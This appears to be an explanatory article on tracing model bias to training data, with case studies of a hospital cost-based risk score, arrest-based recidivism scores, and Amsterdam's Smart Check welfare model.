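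The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes an argument that post-hoc explanations can't prove the absence of discrimination under EU law. One reason is that LIME relies on random samples, so it can give different explanations of the same decision, and some other methods wrongly assume that inputs are independent. The other is that EU non-discrimination law concerns outcomes for groups, while these methods mainly describe how inputs contribute to decisions.

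The second reason is slightly overstated, because SHAP values added up by group do give the gap in average scores. But the scores alone also show that gap. An employer can't answer a charge of indirect discrimination with a SHAP value of zero for sex, because a proxy for sex may have produced the same result. The employer would have to show how many men and women the model selected, and justify any difference.

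## Tracing a bias to the training data

Even if an auditor finds that a hiring model scores women lower because of their work experience, the developer still needs to know why the model gives experience so much weight. The answer often lies in the training data, which can produce bias in at least four ways:

| Problem in the data | Example | Test that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples of a group | A face collection has few photographs of Ghanaian men | Add photographs of that group, retrain, and compare the result with adding as many photographs of other people |
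| A misleading correlation between group and label | Most of the nurses in the photographs are women | Weaken the correlation, keep the number of photographs the same, and retrain |
| A label that measures the wrong thing | A hospital records what patients cost, not how ill they are | Compare the scores with a better measure, then retrain on that measure |
| Past decisions that chose who was recorded | A bank knows who repaid only among people it lent to | Collect outcomes for a random sample and see whether the pattern changes |

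These problems can occur together, so confirming one doesn't rule out the others.

### Changing the photographs and retraining

The first two tests are easiest to run on image classifiers, because a developer can change the mix of photographs and retrain. The developer can't tell from a gap in error rates alone which photographs to add, since the cause may be hair length rather than skin tone, as Balakrishnan and colleagues found.

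Rebalancing the training data sometimes reduces bias. It seemed to help the classifier that mistook female doctors for nurses, but not the captioning model that Burns and colleagues studied.

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Tianlu Wang and colleagues (2019) chose photographs so that each label appeared equally often with men and with women. Models trained on these photographs still associated labels with gender about as strongly as models trained on unbalanced data. One likely reason is that labels describe only part of a picture. If the women in a collection cook in home kitchens and the men cook in restaurants, the background still reveals gender, even when as many men as women are cooking.

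Models can also exaggerate a correlation, which researchers call bias amplification. In *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), Jieyu Zhao and colleagues trained a model to describe who was doing what in a photograph. Women were 67 percent of the people cooking in the training photographs, but the model labeled 84 percent of the cooks in new photographs as women.

A classifier can exaggerate a correlation in its training data when it has to choose one label for each picture. Suppose 67 of 100 cooks are women, and a classifier can reliably identify gender in half the pictures. For the other half, the most accurate label is always "woman". The classifier will then label about 84 of the cooks as women, about 34 in the clear pictures plus all 50 in the unclear ones. If it instead gave each unclear picture a 67 percent probability of showing a woman, the average would stay at 67 percent.

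### Ranking training examples by their influence

Retraining a large model for every suspicion is expensive. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), estimate how an output would change if one training example were missing, without retraining:

change in output ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

Here n is the number of training examples. ∇L describes how the error on the removed example changes as the model's weights change, and ∇f describes how the output the auditor is studying changes with them. H describes how sharply the average error curves around the trained weights. An example has a large influence if removing it would shift the weights in a direction that changes this output a lot.

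Suppose a model predicts the average of ten past values. The average is 5, and one of the values is 14. If the loss is half the squared error, ∇f and H are both 1 and ∇L is 5 − 14 = −9. The formula estimates that removing the 14 would change the prediction by −0.9. The exact change is −1, because the other nine values average 4.

If a classifier labels a photograph of a female doctor "nurse", an auditor could rank the training photographs by their influence on that prediction and check whether the most influential ones are mislabeled or show only female nurses.

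The formula assumes that training found the best possible weights and that the error curves upward in every direction from there. Neural networks often violate both assumptions. Basu, Pope and Feizi found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) that the estimates are often wrong for deep networks.

Even accurate rankings would miss some causes of bias. If 10,000 photographs of female nurses together create a stereotype, removing any one of them barely changes the model. A ranking also can't include photographs that nobody collected, and it is little help when every label in the data measures the wrong thing. The auditor also has to start from an output that reveals the bias, such as the prediction for a tagged X-ray in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues.

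### A health score that predicted cost

The best-documented case of a wrong label is a commercial score that US hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3 percent of scores for its program. At that cutoff, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Medical measurements also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score.

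The score did not use race. Its developer had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and it was about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A score that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

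Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs as well as the scores, so they could test this explanation by training new models in the same way on different labels:

| What the model predicts | Black patients in the top 3 percent | Share of all costs in the top 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

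Changing the label while keeping the same patients, inputs and training method nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected. This is strong evidence that the label caused much of the disparity.

The paper's best-known figure, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent in the Black share of patients above the cutoff, comes from a different calculation. Using the original score, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This calculation shows how far the original score was from treating equally ill patients alike, but the retrained models are a better guide to what a new label would achieve.

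The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, because doctors can record only the conditions they diagnose. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count could still understate their needs.

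Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, propose a test for deciding in advance whether to change a label or collect more data. They train a small network to compress and rebuild each group's records, then use its errors to estimate how many examples from that group it would need to learn from. If the estimates for high-cost patients differ greatly between two races, "high cost" probably describes different kinds of patient in each.

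Using records from 1,024 patients, they estimated that one race needed about 1.4 times as many examples as the other when the label was total cost. With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. For chest X-rays, collecting more data in the way the test indicated reduced the gaps in AUC between groups by 29 to 96.5 percent, depending on the diagnosis. The test is useful for comparing labels, but it can't show that a label measures need. If doctors miss half the illnesses in one group, the patients they do diagnose could still look much like the diagnosed patients in the other group.

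### Arrests and offenses

Recidivism scores have a similar problem. Nobody can observe every offense, so developers train and test the scores on new arrests, convictions or prison terms. As *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) explains, groups can have different rearrest rates because they offend at different rates or because police treat them differently.

Unequal arrest rates matter for the main defense of COMPAS, which is that a flag means about the same for Black and white defendants. In the corrected Broward data, 55 percent of flagged Black defendants and 49 percent of flagged white defendants were arrested again. Suppose police arrest 90 percent of Black reoffenders but only 75 percent of white ones, and never arrest an innocent person. Then about 61 percent of flagged Black defendants and 65 percent of flagged white defendants would have reoffended, reversing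 the gap. Swapping the two arrest rates would give about 73 and 54 percent, widening the original gap. An auditor who has only arrest records can't tell which of these three pairs of figures is closest to the true reoffending rates.

The evidence of racial bias in arrest data varies by type of crime. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites research finding that Black people face a higher risk of arrest for offenses that police go looking for, such as drug and traffic offenses. Scores that predict any new arrest are therefore likely to overstate Black defendants' relative risk of committing these offenses.

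For violent crime, many researchers consider arrests a much better measure. The racial mix of violent offenders that victims describe in surveys roughly matches the mix of people arrested, and police have less discretion over whether to make an arrest. Fogliato and colleagues tested this view on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one offender and one victim, both Black or white. Arrests were more common when the offender was white:

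| Offense | Arrests, white offenders | Arrests, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Much of the gap comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54 percent led to an arrest and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less.

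These figures are good evidence that arrest data don't always exaggerate Black offending, but they don't show that arrests are a reliable label. The figures leave out unreported crimes. Arrest rates also differ so much between offenses that a score trained on arrests could badly underestimate the risk of rape compared with the risk of assault.

*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) argues that comparing people with the same arrest record can also hide bias. If police make an arrest for one in five offenses by one group and one in ten by another, a person with two arrests has committed about 10 offenses in the first group and about 20 in the second. A score that treats these two people alike looks fair only because the comparison ignores this difference. To adjust for it, the study divides arrests in Harris County, Texas, by arrest rates estimated from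 two national surveys. This is sensible, but the contrast between Memphis and Nashville suggests that a national rate could be badly wrong for a single county.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid the problems that Rotterdam had with its welfare score. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to select which new welfare applications to investigate, a job that caseworkers did by hand. Lighthouse Reports investigated Smart Check with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city disclosed the model and ran the journalists' tests on the applicants' real data, which privacy law prevented it from sharing.

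Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the score. It had 15 inputs, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of the MIT Technology Review article.

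Using a readable model didn't fix the problems with those records. The city admitted that the "investigation-worthy" label was subjective. More than half the training cases had that label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice.

As its measure of bias, the city chose the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. It also checked the caseworkers' decisions, which few organizations do before introducing a model. The bias changed direction twice:

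| | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often | Women more often |
| First model, 2022 | Non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often | Men 14% more often |
| Reweighted model, before launch | About equal | Men still more often |
| Live pilot, 2023 | Dutch applicants more often | Women 22% more often |

The first model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, the gap depended on the measure. The model wrongly flagged 17.7 percent of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 percent of all Dutch ones. Among applicants who didn't need investigation, it flagged 43.9 percent of the non-Dutch and 25.9 percent of the Dutch. But a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, 39.6 percent compared with 33.3 percent for non-Dutch applicants,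 so the measures conflicted as they had for COMPAS.

The model's errors ran in the opposite direction to the caseworkers' errors, so copying their prejudice would not explain them. The way caseworkers chose cases could explain both patterns. Suppose 10 percent of Dutch and 10 percent of non-Dutch applications have serious errors. Caseworkers investigate 100 Dutch applicants and find errors in 50, then investigate only the 50 most suspicious non-Dutch applicants and find errors in 40. They have wrongly investigated 50 Dutch applicants and 10 non-Dutch applicants, but a model trained on these records would learn that non-Dutch applicants have errors 80 percent of the time and Dutch applicants only 50 percent. Nobody has shown that this happened in Amsterdam. Investigating a random sample of applications would test it, and Rotterdam planned to train its replacement model on randomly sampled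 cases.

Amsterdam instead reweighted the training data. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants are labeled "investigation-worthy". To make the rate 50 percent in both groups, the developer gives each Western applicant with that label a weight of 1.25 and each non-Western applicant with it a weight of 0.83. The weights are swapped for applicants without the label. This makes inputs that stand in for nationality less useful for predicting the label.

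This removed most of the nationality gap before launch. But the gap in how often flags were wrong grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between parents and other applicants. The city hadn't checked the results for parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that reweighting by nationality could leave bias against smaller groups, such as migrant women. A council of benefit recipients and advocates had asked the city to stop the project.

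The city still ran a live pilot in 2023, using the model on nearly 1,600 applications. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while *Researchworthiness*, the city's own entry in the government's Algorithm Register, dates it from April to July.) The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants.

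The cutoff was probably too low, since the model had learned from data in which over half the cases were "investigation-worthy". That would explain the extra flags but not the change in the direction of the bias. Chance may have contributed. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 13.5 percent of the men and 16.5 percent of the women, the women's error rate would be 22 percent higher. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.5 to 6.5 percentage points, so the true difference could easily be zero. The real shares may have been different, but a pilot of this size can't measure such gaps precisely.

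Staff wanted about another year to test and refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later said it would have been very difficult to justify a model with "enormous bias". The city estimated the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. It returned to using caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that going back to caseworkers was also a choice to accept bias.

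### Whether the data are the whole cause

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) used causal methods to separate the racial bias in ProPublica's COMPAS data from the bias that a model adds. They found that common regression models made the bias in the data worse, and they disagree with researchers who argue that a model mostly reflects the bias in its data. They also argue that making a score fairer need not make it less accurate in the sense that matters, because accuracy is usually measured against rearrest data, which is itself biased.

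The second argument is sound in principle, since a score can get worse at predicting arrests while getting better at predicting offenses. Whether this happens depends on how arrests differ from offenses, and the evidence on violent crime shows that the difference isn't always in the direction the argument requires.

Their amplification result is weaker evidence about COMPAS itself. They call ProPublica's file the COMPAS training dataset, but it contains scores that COMPAS had already given and arrests that came later, so COMPAS can't have learned from it. Causal methods also can't adjust for the questionnaire answers missing from the file.

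*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* provides better evidence that the choice of model matters. It compares two medical risk scores, one with race as an input and one without. Family history was less completely recorded for Black patients, and the score without race underestimated their risk. Black people made up 66.1 percent of the half with the highest predicted risk under that score, and 74.4 percent under the score with race. The flaw was in the data, but how much it affected Black patients depended on whether the score included race.

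The bias in the hospital score is harder to classify because it resulted from the objective as much as from the data. The hospital's records contained both costs and illnesses, and someone chose to predict costs. Obermeyer and colleagues, however, describe the solution as changing the data, specifically the labels, and say that no new training technique was necessary.

A developer can test how much the choice of inputs, labels or cutoffs affects a disparity by training several models on the same data and varying those choices. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote legal scholars and computer scientists who say that a prediction problem almost always has several models with equivalent accuracy. If one of them has a much smaller disparity and the developer chooses another, the data alone isn't to blame for the larger disparity.
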